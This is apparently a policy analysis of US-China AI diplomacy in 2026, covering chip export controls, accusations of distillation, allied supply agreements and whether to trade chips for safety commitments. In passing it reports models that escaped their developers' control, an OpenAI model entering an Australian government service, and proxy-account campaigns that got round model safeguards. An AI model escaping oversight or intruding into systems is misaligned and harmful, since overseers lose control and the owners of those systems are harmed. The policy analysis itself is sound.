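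Biden's officials kept adding export controls while they sought AI talks with China. They published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) just before the first summit at which they proposed AI talks, and the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) just after the two presidents agreed on nuclear weapons. Their last big rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also covered the weights of some closed models. Trump's officials decided not to enforce its country-by-country limits. But according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), an exporter still needs a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going.

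The one clear loosening of US export controls had little effect. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced BIS's presumption of refusing H200 sales to China with a case-by-case review. Washington then cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. By July an American trade official said very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Beijing had complained for years that it could not buy American chips, yet it did not let its companies take most of those on offer. It may have wanted to protect its own chipmakers, or have been holding out for better chips.

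A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could pay a data centre in Malaysia to train a model on them. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring data centres abroad that serve companies from China and some other countries to identify their users. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) quotes the rule's aim of making it harder for Chinese and other affected companies "to train advanced SI models". Firms with sales under way have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get licences.

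The timing of the chip export rule had more to do with a scandal in Washington than with the AI talks. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and linked it to the affair. Bessent had just said publicly that Commerce was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. If Trump was right, the wish to keep good relations with Beijing delayed the controls for a while, although the controls are usually described as an obstacle to good relations.

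Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for a return to "consultation and cooperation", in the words of Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement mentioned the AI Dialogue. Two days later, Xi asked Trump for closer work on AI risks. So far, the controls have limited what officials discuss more than whether they meet.

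### The accusation of copying

On 23 April 2026, three weeks before Trump flew to Beijing, his science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum on "distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it picks up abilities that were expensive to develop. Companies often do this with their own models. Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of doing it to American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* reports that the campaigns allegedly used networks of proxy accounts and tricks to get round the models' safeguards.

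American companies had made the accusation first. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Those figures come from the accuser, though Anthropic is also best placed to count. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American developers and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable, but imposed no sanctions. He also argued that copied abilities might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

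China's Foreign Ministry called the US accusation of industrial-scale AI theft "slander", according to 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*, which cites an Ars Technica report. An article from Fudan University presents the memo as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese open models.

Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* lists the memo, along with sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries, among several moves by officials hostile to China that undercut the case for better relations before the summit. These moves did not prevent an agreement on AI talks. In June, Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and protect American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. This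 second order did not stop the plans for September.

The accusation could still hinder cooperation once specialists meet. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the American side would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Laboratories catch hackers partly by spotting suspicious patterns across accounts, and they catch copying in much the same way. An Anthropic engineer who told Moonshot how Anthropic finds hackers would therefore also be explaining how to copy Claude undetected. To avoid this, the two sides could exchange descriptions of attacks without saying how they found them.

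Congress could disrupt the talks more abruptly. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for copying and authorise sanctions on them. If it became law and the list named the leading Chinese developers, the engineers most useful to a technical exchange would work for companies under sanctions.

### The allied supply agreement

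In the days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced another measure, the San Francisco Declaration. In it, the United States and its partners in Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and mineral supplies, agreed to protect technology and infrastructure that AI depends on. According to a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times' report, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had signed, and Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. This list has eight partners that had signed, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) counts nine.

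The signatories set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, Radar Digital reported. They will identify facilities vulnerable to Chinese influence and share information about where they rely too heavily on one supplier. For now this is a plan to coordinate, but a Chinese official would reasonably expect it to lead to restrictions later.

Beijing's reaction was mild, at least on the public record. *媒体：美国及盟友拟联手保护AI供应链，防范中国影响* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats earlier Chinese statements against the abuse of export controls and the politicisation of technology, but has no new statement on the declaration itself. The chip rule came out a day later and affected Chinese companies immediately, so it may have taken up Beijing's attention.

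### Taiwan

Disputes over Taiwan have stopped other US-China talks, but there is no public evidence that they stopped talks on AI. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The next month China agreed in principle to a second round of AI talks. Chinese officials apparently treated the two subjects separately, even though diplomats were handling both.

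The trade channel also seems better protected than the military one. In December 2025 Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion. China sanctioned American defence companies and held large exercises around the island, but the trade truce survived. Beijing loses little by cancelling a meeting between generals, while cancelling a trade round could bring back tariffs. But Axios reported that Xi warned Trump during the Beijing summit that mishandling Taiwan could produce "an extremely dangerous situation", and in a real crisis the trade talks would probably stop as well.

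### Trump's opposition to regulation

Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

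Reporters differ on whether Trump rejected "robust" or "globalist" regulation. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses "globalist", and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also describes his target as global rules. The difference matters to a negotiator because rejecting "robust" regulation means rejecting strict rules at home too, while rejecting "globalist" regulation may only mean rejecting an international regulator. "Globalist" would match the language Kratsios used in September, but an official should check a recording before quoting either version.

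Later that day Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is consistent with his opposition to regulation if "guardrails" means warnings and voluntary practices. His opposition has not blocked the dialogue, because no one in it has publicly proposed a regulation, but it does limit what American officials can agree to.

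### What helped, and who says so

Officials on both sides have cited their presidents' instructions as a reason for the talks. Bessent said in his November speech that the United States had begun the new dialogue at Trump's direction, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said the New York round was guided by the "important consensus between the two heads of state", Global Times reported. Chinese officials use that phrase routinely, so Bessent's statement is better evidence of a president's direct role.

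The approaching summit probably prompted officials to act on the instruction and meet. On his way into the New York talks, Bessent said they would "set the stage for our leaders' meeting", as quoted in *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). He was talking about the whole agenda, so it is an inference that the summit helped the AI talks in particular. The timing supports it, since officials held their AI session four days before the presidents met in Washington.

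Tying the talks to the leaders' meetings also makes them depend on two people. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The talks could stall when one of them is no longer in charge, or when they have no meeting planned. Four meetings in a year is very unusual and unlikely to happen again in 2027.

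Analysts infer from what each side stood to lose that the trade truce made the AI talks possible, though neither government has said so. The truce capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 per cent, after they had briefly passed 100 per cent. China in turn suspended its export controls on rare earths, which carmakers and chipmakers need. Both arrangements were due to expire on 10 November 2026, so the officials who met in New York in September had to discuss an extension anyway.

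Axios wrote in May that Trump wanted no more economic shocks in an election year, and that Xi believed stability would help China build up its army and technology. Trump's reason has weakened now that his party has lost the midterm elections. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm sales would be easier to agree on than AI or chips and could build trust. That is plausible, but decades of soybean trade have not led the two countries to trust each other much.

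The other reason American officials have given for the talks is worry about hacking. Bessent used Mythos as his example when he discussed AI talks in May, and Chow reported that concern had risen in both capitals after its release. The warnings officials heard at Bletchley in 2023 were mostly about future systems, but by the autumn of 2026 they had test results and real incidents, such as the OpenAI model that entered an Australian government service. Bessent's proposal for alerts addressed this kind of incident.

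### Keeping chips out, or trading them

The United States kept chips out of both attempts at AI talks, and Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip controls at the Beijing summit either. The United States could instead loosen some controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety.

Those who want to keep chip export controls separate from AI safety commitments can point out that chips delivered to a Chinese data centre will work for years, while a promise to test models for dangerous abilities could lapse in a week without anyone abroad noticing. Trading one for the other would also give Beijing a reason to withhold ordinary safety measures until it got something in return. The president would face opposition in Congress as well. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips.

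The case for exchanging chips for safety commitments is that, if the chip controls are China's main complaint, an American team that refuses to discuss them can expect only promises that require no concessions from China. People at Chinese laboratories made a version of this argument to Graylin in July. No senior official in either government is known to have proposed such an exchange. Beijing has asked Washington to drop the controls because it considers them unjust, and has not publicly offered anything on AI safety in return.

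American officials have already eased export controls in exchange for minerals. In July 2025 they lifted limits on selling chip-design software to China as part of a rare-earths arrangement. After the Busan meeting, they agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended the American trade blacklist to listed companies' subsidiaries, while China suspended its newest rare-earth controls. So the controls are negotiable when Washington wants something badly enough. But rare-earth deliveries are easier to verify than commitments on AI, because an importer can see at once whether a shipment has arrived.

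A trade of chips for safety testing would have to let either side stop. Suppose Washington licensed 20,000 advanced chips a quarter to a Chinese developer, and the developer let outside testers examine each new model before releasing it. If the developer turned the testers away in the third quarter, Washington would stop after 40,000 chips, which would limit its loss. Both governments would have to accept the testers, and the developer would have to want the chips. The blocked H200s suggest that Beijing might refuse anything but the best chips.

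For the next year, keeping chips out of the AI talks is the better choice. The two sides are working on definitions and warnings, which China has been willing to discuss without concessions in return. Chinese officials still need somewhere to raise the chip controls, and they can do so in the trade talks. If Washington later wants a major concession, such as outside inspection of Chinese laboratories, it should expect to offer something in return, and China has asked for chips most often.

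### The dispute over talking at all

Supporters in Washington make two main arguments for the talks. Jeannette Chu, the former export-control attaché, says the talks show Americans where Chinese AI is going. Bessent says they can prevent a misunderstanding.

The public record gives little support to the first claim. At the Geneva talks, American officials learned what Beijing would complain about, but they came away disagreeing about whether Chinese indifference to the larger risks was real. Outsiders have learned the most about Chinese models by testing them after their makers published the weights, which requires no diplomacy. Officials may have learned more in private. Talks are probably most useful for learning what testing can't reveal, such as who in Beijing would decide to shut a model down.

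The claim about accidents is easier to believe, because models have escaped their developers' control, but it is also untested. Neither government is known to have sent the other an alert, and the channel for sending one is not known to be open.

Nothing agreed so far would slow American AI companies, which is what opponents of the talks fear. Beijing isn't asking for a slowdown either, and has dismissed the industry's own proposal for one as fearmongering, according to Stan. The companies themselves and the US government caused the biggest delays to American models in 2026. The objection would deserve more weight if the talks moved from warnings to limits, especially if Washington would obey those limits but could not check whether China did.

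Critics also say that Beijing uses talks to gain time, and they have some evidence. If Lutnick did delay restrictions to avoid upsetting China, good relations gave Chinese companies longer access to American chips. The Commerce and Justice departments give a different account. They say that Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Any delay would also have been meant to help the wider relationship, not the AI Dialogue in particular. In November, Washington issued its rule three days before a summit, so the talks did not protect China from it.

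Critics also say that the talks legitimise Beijing. The talks do give China some status. Bessent described the two countries as the first and second AI powers, and a Chinese scholar soon told state radio that they would lead global governance together. But the United States gave up only a little prestige, mostly by acknowledging China's obvious position in AI. Britain had already invited China to Bletchley, and most members of China's own AI organisation had joined it before the September announcement.

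On this record, the United States has given up little for the talks, and they have not yet produced much. That is a reasonable basis for continuing them at their present level, but not for delaying a chip rule that officials thought necessary.

### Signs that an obstacle is about to stop the talks

Two signs are more useful than angry statements for judging the prospects for AI talks: whether one side links a dispute to the talks, and whether the officials who would hold them still have a reason to meet. China strongly condemned the November chip rule, but its president discussed AI with Trump that same week.

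| Obstacle | Usually noise | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | A ministry promises countermeasures | A ministry names the AI Dialogue in its protest, or publishes the countermeasures |
| Trade truce | Complaints about farm purchases or minerals | Early January arrives with no trade round planned and no extension |
| Copying | New accusations from American companies | Sanctions on a developer whose staff were due to take part |
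| Allied supply group | More countries sign | The working groups propose joint restrictions on China |
| Taiwan | A warning about the "right thing" | China cancels a trade meeting as well as a military one |
| American politics | Speeches against global rules | An order or law that stops officials from discussing model testing with China |

China often responds to a new restriction by first postponing a meeting without giving a reason. An American official who hears that a Chinese counterpart is "still confirming" a date should ask the trade team whether its own meetings with China are going ahead. If they are, the problem is probably specific to AI, and specialists may be able to fix it. If they aren't, the presidents or their closest aides will have to resolve it.

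The riskiest period is the first seven weeks of 2027. A new Congress meets in early January with Democrats in control, and House Democrats are already asking for records on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The truce expires on 10 January, and the grace period for chip sales ends in mid-February. Trump and Xi have no confirmed date for a meeting after Miami.
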